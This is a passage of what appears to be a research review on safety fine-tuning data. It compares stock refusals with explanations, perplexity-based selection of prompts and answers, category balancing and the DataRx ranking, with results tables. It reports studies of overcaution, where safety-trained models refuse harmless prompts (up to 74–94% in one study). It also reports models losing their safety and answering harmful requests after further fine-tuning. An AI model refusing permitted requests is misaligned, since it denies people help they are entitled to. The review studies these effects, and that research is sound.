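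A refusal sentence is shorter than an answer from Qwen3-8B and explains less, so moving from templates to ordinary safe answers changes length and explanation as well as variety. Comparing the set built from one refusal sentence with the set built from ten isolates the effect of variety better, because both contain only short refusals. Huang and colleagues plot these results without giving a table of values, and they tested the models on the same harmful prompts used in training.

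They had predicted the pattern from an equation for how fine-tuning changes the probability S of a safe answer. In a simplified version, each answer is a single token, and training on one answer has no direct effect on similar ones. The change in S is then proportional to

S × (1 − S) × (rebound + drive)

where

rebound = −S × Σ a² + (1 − S) × Σ u²

Here a is the probability of each safe answer among all safe answers, and u is the probability of each unsafe answer among all unsafe answers. The drive depends on the new training data and should be small if that data has nothing to do with safety. A negative total means the model becomes less safe.

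Suppose S is 0.9 and the unsafe probability is spread evenly over 100 answers, so that Σ u² is 0.01. If the model always gives the same safe answer, Σ a² is 1 and the rebound is about −0.90. If it gives ten safe answers equally often, Σ a² is 0.1 and the rebound is about −0.09. Fine-tuning takes probability away from existing answers, and it takes more from an answer the more likely that answer already is, so a single dominant answer loses more than ten less likely ones do together.

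The real difference between one template and ten should be smaller than tenfold, because the ten sentences share most of their words. Huang and colleagues couldn't measure the rebound in models of this size, so their experiments test only the direction of the prediction. The theory is also about how concentrated a model's safe answers are, whereas perplexity measures how likely a particular answer is. An answer that was unlikely under the original model can become dominant after safety training.

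### How surprising a refusal is to a pretrained model

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) studied both properties in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*. They first gave 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions to Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, which had already gone through safety training. The most common five-word opening appeared in about 1% of answers to harmless instructions and more than 20% of answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". Self-BLEU, computed here across prompts, was also much higher for answers to harmful instructions.

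They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on harmful prompts with different kinds of answers. After about 100 training steps, it reproduced a fixed refusal almost perfectly, even for harmful prompts it hadn't seen. It learned an unrelated fixed sentence just as quickly. When the answers were written for each prompt, its output shared far fewer words with the target text, which is unsurprising since such answers can be worded in many ways.

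One test measured how strongly each kind of answer would change the model. It used gradients from a single batch of four harmful prompts, without updating any weights, and covered only the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into token scores.

| Answer | Average loss | Equivalent perplexity | Gradient size | Similarity to refusal gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 846 | 58.56 | 1.00 |
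| Unrelated fixed text | 7.09 | 1,200 | 54.37 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 74 | 26.22 | 0.23 |
| Answer written for the prompt | 1.23 | 3.4 | 7.34 | −0.05 |

The third column is the exponential of the loss, assuming the loss is the usual average per token. The last column is the cosine of the angle between each gradient and the fixed refusal's gradient, so a value near zero means the two would change the weights in unrelated directions.

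The fixed refusal had almost as high a perplexity as unrelated text. Its gradient was eight times as large as the gradient from an answer written for the prompt, which fits the earlier finding that unlikely tokens change a model more. Using the same explanation for every prompt gave a result between the two, so a longer template doesn't have the same effect as an answer that refers to the request.

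Length could still explain some of the difference, since a few surprising opening words raise the perplexity of a short refusal much more than that of a long explanation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't separate length from the other differences between the answers, and four prompts are too few for a precise estimate.

### Safety before and after further training

For their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. The safe answers to the harmful instructions were either stock refusals from a fixed list, refusals that the instruction-tuned version of each model wrote by default, or explanations of why the request was harmful. The researchers first had to weaken the tendency to refuse in the models that wrote the explanations, because those models would normally refuse.

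Each model was then trained on another 10,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca. The table shows the share of harmful answers on AdvBench before and after this second stage. A language-model judge scored answers on a five-point scale of harm, and those scoring below 3 count as safe. The "safety kept" column is the share of safe answers after the second stage divided by the share before it. Perplexity is measured with the original pretrained model and averaged over the trained model's answers to safety prompts.

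| Model and safety answers | Harmful before | Harmful after | Safety kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, stock refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% | 50% | 5.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary refusals | 46.5% | 63.8% | 68% | 2.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, explanations | 28.8% | 58.7% | 58% | 2.52 |
| Mistral 7B, stock refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% | 18% | 30.00 |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary refusals | 18.3% | 73.2% | 33% | 7.39 |
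| Mistral 7B, explanations | 10.5% | 70.1% | 33% | 2.78 |
| Llama 3 8B, stock refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35% | 38.38 |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary refusals | 37.7% | 68.7% | 50% | 6.54 |
| Llama 3 8B, explanations | 35.1% | 60.6% | 61% | 3.58 |

Training on explanations led to the lowest rates of harmful answers in all three models, before and after further training. After further training, the models gave harmful answers to 58.7–70.1% of the AdvBench prompts with explanations and 74.8–86.5% with stock refusals. In Wu and colleagues' test, refusals survived fine-tuning on code, probably because that training was very light.

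Models trained with explanations were safer after further training partly because they started out safer. In every model, explanations preserved a larger share of the initial safety than stock refusals did, but they clearly beat ordinary refusals only in Llama. Mistral showed no real difference between explanations and ordinary refusals, and Qwen kept more of its initial safety with ordinary refusals. The evidence that explanations make safety last longer is therefore stronger when they are compared with stock refusals than with refusals in general.

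A separate test with Llama replaced Alpaca with 7,473 maths problems from GSM8K. The share of harmful requests refused fell from 60.6% to 16.2% in the model trained on stock refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% in the model trained on explanations. The model trained on explanations therefore kept about half of its refusals, compared with about a quarter for the model trained on stock refusals.

Explanations may also have a drawback, because explaining why something is dangerous can tell a reader more than a bare refusal does. Zhang and colleagues graded Llama's AdvBench answers with a different method and found harmful details above their main threshold in 20.8% of responses with explanations and 23.5% with stock refusals. At a stricter threshold for specific detail, the rate was higher with explanations, at 5.2% compared with 4.0%, a difference of only about six of the 520 prompts.

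### When stock wording doesn't cause false refusals

Training the same Llama models on explanations instead of stock refusals did not reduce false refusals. The models refused 9.2% of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts after training on stock refusals, 8.0% after ordinary refusals and 9.6% after explanations. Stock refusals and explanations differed by one prompt, whereas Kim and Kim found a gap of 32 percentage points with a similar Llama model.

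The number of general instructions in the training data may explain the disagreement. Kim and Kim used about four for every safety example, while Zhang and colleagues used nine and had nearly nine times as many in total. A model trained on more examples of helpful answers may learn to answer most requests, whatever the refusals look like. The two groups also used different judges and different kinds of explanations.

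The share of safety data doesn't determine the rate of false refusals by itself. At the same 10% share, Liu and colleagues reported 74% false refusals, about eight times the rate in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with stock refusals. Liu and colleagues' model was much smaller, though, and their measure may not be comparable. Kim and Kim's controlled comparison shows that stock refusals can encourage false refusals, but other training choices can matter at least as much.

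### Why the choice of scoring model matters

A stock refusal may have high perplexity before safety training and low perplexity after it, which would explain the conflicting results. This is an inference, since none of these studies scored the same template with one model at both stages. The Tulu 3 models used by Liu and colleagues had already trained on the kind of safety answers they were scoring, while the models that Zhang and colleagues used for scoring had only been pretrained. Zhang and colleagues also found that Llama could learn a fixed refusal within about 100 steps, so the change could happen quickly.

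Huang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They trained Gemma 2 2B on safe answers written by Qwen3-8B, then on harmful answers until its safety rate returned to its starting level. In one run, the average log-probability per token of the safe answers rose from −1.376 before both stages of training to −1.041 afterwards, which corresponds to a fall in perplexity from about 4.0 to 2.8. The safe answers were therefore still more predictable to the model than at the start, even though its measured safety had returned to its original level. Two other runs gave nearly the same figures.

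Safety training a scoring model on stock refusals could reverse which answer low-perplexity selection keeps. After pretraining alone, the model might give a stock refusal a perplexity of 30 and a specific explanation a perplexity of 3, so selection would keep the explanation. After safety training, it might give them perplexities of 1.3 and 2.5, so selection would keep the refusal.

GRAPE scores candidate answers with the target model before fine-tuning. If that model has only been pretrained, GRAPE should tend to remove stock refusals when the pool offers a more natural safe answer. It could instead reinforce them if the model has already learned the refusal template. Repeated selection might even shift from removing stock refusals to reinforcing them, if a few got through an early round and the newly trained model scored the candidates in the next round.

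Selective token masking, the method Wu and colleagues tested, could have a different problem. With a pretrained scoring model, it might mask the surprising first words of a refusal and train only on the predictable words that follow, so the model being trained would get little practice at starting a refusal. A scoring model that already refuses would leave those first words unmasked. Wu and colleagues used scoring models that already refuse, but their training data didn't include refusals, so their results don't test this.

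Pretrained models differ in how much perplexity they assign to stock refusals. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, the average perplexity after training on stock refusals was 5.43 under Qwen, 30.00 under Mistral and 38.38 under Llama. Qwen's pretraining data may have contained more chatbot-style text, but the researchers didn't investigate the cause. They do cite earlier work showing that pretrained models sometimes refuse harmful requests. A pretrained scoring model therefore won't necessarily assign high perplexity to stock refusals.

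*ThinkSafe* (2026) compared training a reasoning model on safety data it wrote itself with training it on safety data from models in a different family. Data from another family could improve safety but consistently reduced reasoning ability. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points on reasoning after training on data from a DeepSeek model.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested rewriting existing safety data to fit the target model. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the original data, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for the DirectRefusal dataset and 21.2% for another, while safety stayed about the same. Models lost more reasoning ability when the training data was further from what they would normally write. These results support using the target model as the scoring model, but they don't show whether refusals became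 more varied.

### Low perplexity without better safety

Choosing the training method with the lower perplexity can produce the less safe model, even when the right model is used to measure perplexity. Measured with Qwen, outputs after training on ordinary refusals had an average perplexity of 2.37, compared with 2.52 after training on explanations. But training on ordinary refusals led to harmful answers more often, both immediately (46.5% against 28.8%) and after further training (63.8% against 58.7%).

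Llama is a more extreme example. In one variant, Zhang and colleagues trained it to give a stock refusal after an unsafe opening, which was meant to help it recover once it had begun to answer a harmful request. Its outputs had a perplexity of 3.59, almost the same as the 3.58 for the version trained to give explanations. But before further training, 77.4% of its answers on AdvBench were harmful, compared with 35.1% for the explanation version. Harmful text can be as predictable as a good explanation, so perplexity alone can't be used to distinguish them.

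Across their training variants, Zhang and colleagues compared perplexity with the rise in harmfulness during further training. For each combination of model and safety dataset, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.67, so higher perplexity generally went with a greater loss of safety. When they pooled the results, the correlation fell to 0.28, which means a straight-line relationship accounts for about 8% of the variation. Reducing perplexity below 3 brought little further benefit.

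They recommend using perplexity only for a quick comparison of safety answers, followed by direct safety tests. The training variants differ in length, variety and content, which may explain some of the correlation. The pooled correlation also combines scores from three models that assign very different perplexities to refusals, which would weaken it even if perplexity worked well within each model.

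Zhang and colleagues applied low-perplexity selection to safe answers. They sampled 50 answers per prompt from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model without specific safety training, and used a harm-scoring model to identify the safe ones. They then chose one safe answer per prompt as the preferred example for preference training. They also devised a selection rule that favoured answers scoring well on both helpfulness and safety.

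| Preferred safe answer | Harmful after preference training | Harmful after further harmless training |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest perplexity | 14.8% | 58.6% |
| Random | 11.9% | 61.0% |
| Highest perplexity | 12.9% | 65.8% |
| Helpful and safe | 13.3% | 60.8% |

Low-perplexity selection gave the worst safety immediately after preference training but the best after the later harmless training. Random selection gave the best initial safety but had no advantage over the helpful-and-safe rule after the later training. A developer who tested safety only before the harmless training would therefore have rejected the low-perplexity answers.

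The final advantage over random selection is only 2.3 percentage points, or about 12 of AdvBench's 520 prompts, and the paper doesn't give the variation between runs for this comparison. The gap between the lowest- and highest-perplexity answers is larger, at about 37 prompts. The absolute rates are less certain. In the paper's main preference experiment, the helpful-and-safe rule left Alpaca-7B with 58.1% harmful answers before further training, compared with 13.3% here, so the two experiments must have differed in some important way.

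The pool came from a model without specific safety training, so it may have contained few stock refusals. The result is therefore little evidence of how low-perplexity selection would choose between a template and an explanation when the scoring model already favours the template. The researchers also did not measure how varied the models' answers became under each selection rule. Low-perplexity selection made safe behaviour somewhat more durable in this test, but it could still have made the wording of safe answers more uniform.

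## Which unusual safety requests data selection leaves out

The experiments on safety training mostly compared different answers to the same harmful prompts. Selection can also change which prompts a model sees. In *A Method for Enhancing the Safety of Large Model Generation*, Zhai (2025) built a fine-tuning set of about 200,000 examples, partly by preferring prompts with low perplexity. This is the most direct case of low-perplexity selection in safety data, but Zhai didn't test the perplexity rule by itself.

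### How Zhai selected prompts

Zhai started with Safety-Prompts, a collection of 100,000 Chinese prompts about unsafe situations with replies from ChatGPT. The pipeline then had five steps:

1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct labelled each prompt with a theme, such as fraud or privacy. This gave more than 100 labels, including rare ones that Zhai considered extremely important, such as extremism.
2. Language models wrote another 80,000 prompts on chosen themes. Zhai used models with weak safety training, so that they wouldn't refuse, and a high temperature for variety.
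3. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote a new answer to each prompt, analysing the safety of the request first.
4. A language model computed the perplexity of each prompt, and Qwen-turbo rated the safety of the prompts and the answers.
5. Zhai kept examples with low-perplexity prompts, safe answers and dangerous requests.

The perplexity score was meant to identify prompts that weren't fluent, which is a reasonable worry when weak models write at a high temperature. About 160,000 safety examples remained, and Zhai added 40,000 general instructions. If each prompt supplied one example, the three rules together removed about 20,000 of 180,000 prompts, or 11%. The paper doesn't name the model that computed perplexity or give a cutoff, so we don't know how many prompts the perplexity rule alone removed.

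Zhai fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the result. The model's average on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions, rose by about 4 points from 56. On a new test with about 100 prompts in each of 14 categories, safety improved by more than 30% on average. General ability hardly changed, and the score on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 44.4 to 43.9.

These results don't show whether the perplexity rule helped, because Zhai didn't train a model on the unfiltered prompts or on a random selection of them. Qwen-turbo helped choose the training answers and also judged the answers in the new test, so the model may partly have learned to give answers that Qwen-turbo judges favourably. People checked only the answers whose safety Qwen-turbo judged uncertain.

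### Which prompts are at risk

Prompts are usually much shorter than documents, so a few unusual words can determine their score. A filter could therefore drop a short, urgent question with slang or a drug's name in it and keep a long, polished version of the same question.

Misspellings, dialect and switches between languages should raise perplexity, though the switches may not if the scoring model was trained on mixed-language text. The effect on specialist subjects is harder to predict. Biomedical papers had low perplexity in the Pile, but a long paper gives the scoring model plenty of context, while a one-line question about a rare drug interaction gives it almost none. The rule may also favour machine-written prompts over human ones, since nearly all the documents were human-written in the earlier experiment that picked the highest-perplexity documents from a mixed pool.

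Models already handle some of these prompts inconsistently. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) rewrote each of 440 unsafe requests in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, technical terms, Tamil, Malayalam and simple ciphers. Across more than 50 models, compliance rates varied significantly, and safety was inconsistent for uncommon dialects, technical terms and languages with little training data. Low-perplexity selection would tend to remove training examples in several of the forms where safety is least reliable.

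Zhai's pipeline selects for dangerous requests, so it could also remove unusual prompts that mention danger but make a harmless request. Qwen-turbo might rate the earlier spreadsheet question as safe, for example, even though it mentions an overdose. The pipeline could then reject the prompt even if its perplexity is low.

Other filters based on form carry a similar risk. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) describes a safety dataset limited to prompts of moderate length, on the grounds that very short prompts are too simple and very long ones are often of lower quality. There is also an argument for concentrating on likely prompts. In *ASTPrompter* (2024), training on low-perplexity prompts that provoke unsafe replies made GPT-2 safer, and such prompts are more likely than strange ones to come up in ordinary conversation.

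### The chance of missing a rare scenario

Suppose a scenario makes up 0.1% of a large pool of safety prompts. A random selection of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, by the same formula as for rare text in repeated training. A selection rule that makes the scenario's prompts half as likely to be chosen raises that chance to 61%.

| Chance of selection, compared with random | Missing from 1,000 examples | Missing from 10,000 examples |
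|---|---|---|
| The same | 37% | 0.005% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| One tenth | 90% | 37% |

A safety dataset has to cover many such scenarios. If a pool contains 100 of them, each making up 0.1% of the examples, a random sample of 1,000 examples will miss about 37 scenarios on average. A selection rule that makes each scenario's examples a tenth as likely to be chosen will miss about 90. All 100 scenarios together make up only a tenth of the pool, so a summary of the selected data by broad topic might still look normal.

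Zhai's dataset is large enough that filtering is unlikely to remove a rare scenario entirely. A scenario that made up 0.1% of the pool of 180,000 prompts would have 180 prompts, and 18 would remain even if the filter removed nine in ten. The filter could still eliminate a scenario if nearly all its prompts were among the 20,000 removed, but that would require a very strong link between the scenario and the three scores. The risk is greater for small curated datasets, which have become popular because a few hundred good examples can greatly improve a model's safety.

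### Balancing harm categories

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built *STAR-1*, one of these small datasets, from 529,816 harmful instructions collected from 18 sources. Removing near-duplicates left 40,961, which GPT-4o sorted into eight categories, such as self-harm and privacy. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, then wrote a reasoned answer to each instruction, guided by a written policy for its category. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the relevant policy and sound reasoning. Only the 2,368 examples with full marks on all three remained.

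To get down to 1,000, Wang, Tu and colleagues repeatedly removed the example with the highest value of

discard score = (share of the data from its source) × (share of the data in its category)

An example scores zero if its source or category has a below-average share, which protects examples from rare categories. If a source supplies 40% of the examples and a category makes up 25%, an example from both scores 0.10 and is likely to be removed early.

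The balancing comes after a filter has rejected 94% of the examples, so it can't restore anything the filter removed. Wang, Tu and colleagues acknowledge that some categories had few high-scoring examples. They also excluded instructions that fitted none of the eight categories. Some of those were harmless, but others were borderline cases that people disagree about, such as political controversies that countries treat differently. Unusual requests are more likely than common ones to fit none of the categories.

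Drawing equal numbers from each category would make rare scenarios in small categories less likely to be missed, and those in large categories more likely. Suppose a developer draws 125 examples at random from each of eight categories, and a scenario makes up 0.1% of the pool. Drawing all 1,000 examples at random from the whole pool would miss it 37% of the time. If its category makes up 5% of the pool, the scenario accounts for 2% of that category, and the chance of missing it falls to 8%. If its category makes up 40% of the pool, the scenario accounts for only 0.25% of the category, and the chance of missing it rises to 73%.

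Wang, Tu and colleagues used *STAR-1* to fine-tune five reasoning models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average safety rate on four tests rose from 45.4% to 93.3%. The same model reached 67.1% with 1,000 random examples from the earlier SafeChain dataset, 70.6% with all 40,000 SafeChain examples, and 83.9% with 1,000 lower-scoring examples from the *STAR-1* pool. These comparisons support the strict scoring and the policy-based reasoning, but none removes only the balancing step, so its contribution is unknown.

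### Equal shares against typical examples

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested category balancing more directly. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions, which tends to weaken safety, and mixed in between 50 and 1,000 examples from a pool of 2,483 safety examples. One selection rule drew equal numbers at random from each harm category. Another chose the most typical examples in each category, measured by how close they were in meaning to its centre. They also tried versions that used only refusals of harmful requests, after a preliminary test found that these improved safety most. They call selecting examples by both response type and harm category behaviour-aware sampling.

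The table shows how often the trained models gave unsafe answers to attack prompts in SALAD-Bench, a large safety test.

| Safety examples added | Random | Equal per category | Most typical per category | Equal per category, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 49.5% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 37.1% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 23.9% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 13.3% | 14.6% | 11.9% |
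| 500 | 8.7% | 8.4% | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.4% | 8.7% | 6.3% |

Selecting equal shares beat random selection at every size in the table, usually by a small margin. Selecting only from refusals improved results further, but this extra gain had nearly vanished by 1,000 examples.

Selecting typical examples worked very well with 100 examples, but was slightly worse than random selection from 250 onwards. It is the closest these experiments come to selecting low-perplexity prompts, since both methods favour ordinary prompts over unusual ones. The pattern would make sense if a model first needs clear examples of each kind of harm and later gains more from variety. The evidence for the pattern is thin because typical selection was run only once at each size, though its result at 1,000 examples does fall outside the ±0.9 points that Pham and colleagues report for random selection.

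The paper's abstract reports a 41% reduction in harmfulness from 0.05% additional data, but the 41% matches a run with 100 safety examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000. Pham and colleagues used a test with 14 labelled harm categories but published only averages across them, so there are no published results showing how a rule designed to protect rare categories affected each one.

### Choosing what the model gets wrong

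A developer can look for requests that the target model currently mishandles, rather than balancing topics. In a simple first test of this idea, *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) split harmful prompts into those a model already refused and those it answered unsafely, then gave every prompt the same one-sentence refusal as its training answer. For all three models tested, training on the prompts the model had answered unsafely made it safer. Because the training answers were identical, the difference must come from the prompts.

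*DataRx* turns this into a ranking. It uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes while reading text. From 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compute an average hidden state for refusing and one for complying. Each prompt and answer then gets a refusal score R, which is its similarity to the refusing average minus its similarity to the complying one, averaged over all layers. The ranking uses

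score = R(prompt with the dataset's safe answer) − R(prompt with the model's own answer)

For example, when asked how to deface Mount Rushmore, Llama 3 called the question intriguing before it objected, and its response had an R of −0.10. The dataset's plain refusal had an R of 0.14, so the example scored the difference, 0.24, and ranked near the top.

The main experiments fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks, with safety examples equal to 1% of the task data. The table gives the average rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts for two of the models, with safety data from either BeaverTails or Aegis.

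| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B, BeaverTails | Llama 3 8B, Aegis | Qwen2.5-7B, BeaverTails | Qwen2.5-7B, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 20.2% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Random | 59.2% | 7.5% | 50.1% | 13.8% |
| Equal per category, refusals only | 27.9% | 6.0% | 22.7% | 5.7% |
| Most typical, refusals only | 31.1% | 6.8% | 27.7% | 7.7% |
| *DataRx* | 13.7% | 4.3% | 12.3% | 4.6% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails made both models far less safe than adding nothing. BeaverTails contains harmful answers as well as safe ones, so a random sample can teach a model to comply with harmful requests. *DataRx* considers only refusals, so the paper's headline comparison, 59.2% unsafe answers against 13.7%, exaggerates the benefit of its ranking. The method with equal shares of refusals is a fairer comparison. Relative to that method, *DataRx* cut the rate of unsafe answers by about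 half with BeaverTails, but by only one or two percentage points with Aegis. The exact sizes of these reductions are uncertain, since another table in the paper gives 17.2% and 5.5% for Llama 3 with *DataRx* instead of 13.7% and 4.3%.

This method would rank an odd request in dialect highly if the model answered it badly, whatever the request's perplexity. But nothing in the ranking prevents 100 similar failures from filling the whole selection. In some tests with Aegis, adding more safety data made models less safe, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that narrow coverage may have led the models to overfit to a few kinds of risk. The method also can't select for situations where refusing is the wrong response, such as when someone needs urgent medical advice.

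### Why a missing example need not mean a missing behaviour

A model doesn't need an example of every situation. Pretraining has already exposed it to a great deal of text about poisons, crimes and emergencies, and safety training mostly teaches it how to respond. Training on the 1,000 examples in *STAR-1*, which can't have covered every kind of attack, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's safety rate from 50.0% to 87.6% on WildJailbreak, a set of elaborate attempts to get round safety training. This is only partly evidence of generalisation, because WildJailbreak also supplied about half of the 529,816 instructions from which the examples were selected. Wang, Tu and colleagues removed training prompts that closely resembled test questions, but the remaining prompts could still use the same tactics as the test.

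Zhai's target model had also gone through safety training before fine-tuning on the selected prompts, and Zhai used a very low learning rate. Any situation missing from the 160,000 examples may have appeared in that earlier training, and such light fine-tuning might have changed little of what the model had learned.

Generalisation can also spread refusals to harmless requests. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) selected the prompts that two Llama models most often answered harmfully and trained the models on their own safe answers to them. Attack success rates fell from 11.5% and 20.1% to 1–3%, but refusals of harmless prompts that looked like attacks rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. Mixing in an equal number of such harmless prompts reduced these refusals to 30–51% for the larger model and 52–72% for the smaller one, but raised attack success by 2 to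 6 percentage points.

Training on *STAR-1* also led models to refuse some harmless requests. Adding up to 915 harmless variants of its prompts raised the average score for not refusing such requests from 68.9% to 78.1%, while average safety fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. A model trained mostly on obvious danger might therefore refuse an unusual request from someone in trouble. Whether it does depends as much on the examples included in its training data as on those left out.

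### What average safety scores leave out

If a scenario makes up 0.1% of a test, complete failure on it lowers the average by at most 0.1 percentage points. The average can also rise when a whole broad category doesn't improve. In Zhai's results, the SafetyBench average rose by about 4 points, but the score for unfairness and bias stayed at 46.7. The trained model's average passed that of Llama2-Chinese-chat-7B, an older and larger model, even though that model scored 66.4 on unfairness and bias.

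Safety tests have also covered subjects unevenly. Xie and colleagues sorted ten earlier test sets into 44 categories and found that requests about self-harm were less than a third as common as requests about fraud. Their own test has ten requests in every category, so failing one category completely would lower a model's average by 2.3 percentage points. Refusal rates varied widely between categories. Nearly every model refused most requests for harassment, but only Gemini-1.5-flash consistently refused to give legal advice. This variation partly reflects disagreement over what a model ought to refuse.

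Testing a category with ten requests can reveal that a model ignores it, but can miss a moderate weakness. A model that complies with 20% of the harmful requests in a category has an 11% chance of refusing all ten. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, a tester would need 59 prompts with no failures. The wording of the prompts also matters. Refusals on AdvBench survived light fine-tuning with token masking, but AdvBench phrases every request as a command.

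Refusal rates also can't measure whether a reply helps the user. *SORRY-Bench* counts any reply as a refusal if it gives no real assistance with the unsafe request, so a bare apology would count the same as a reply that directs a suicidal person to immediate support.

*Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's open chat models, calls safety "inherently a long-tail problem" because the difficulty comes from a few very specific cases. It examines the whole distribution of safety scores, which is more informative than an average, and finds fewer very low scores after safety training. However, it doesn't identify which subjects still receive them. *MiniMax-01* (2025) describes widening the pool of prompts before selection by combining prompts written for specific harm categories with real users' questions from the web and variations on known attacks.

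A test with one answer per prompt can miss rare failures even on a well-chosen prompt. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, 100 samples have a 90% chance of containing none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model instead, then weighting each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This estimates the original model's failure rate from far fewer samples, but someone still has to think of the prompt.

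Two literature searches found no study that varies the perplexity of safety prompts and then tests the model on rare safety situations. Zhang and colleagues varied the perplexity of the safe answers in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, and the *DataRx* experiment varied how well the model already handled the prompts. A direct test would train separate copies of one model on low-perplexity, random and high-perplexity prompts from the same pool, with the same number of examples and the same kind of answers. It would then score each rare situation separately, including those where the right response is to help.
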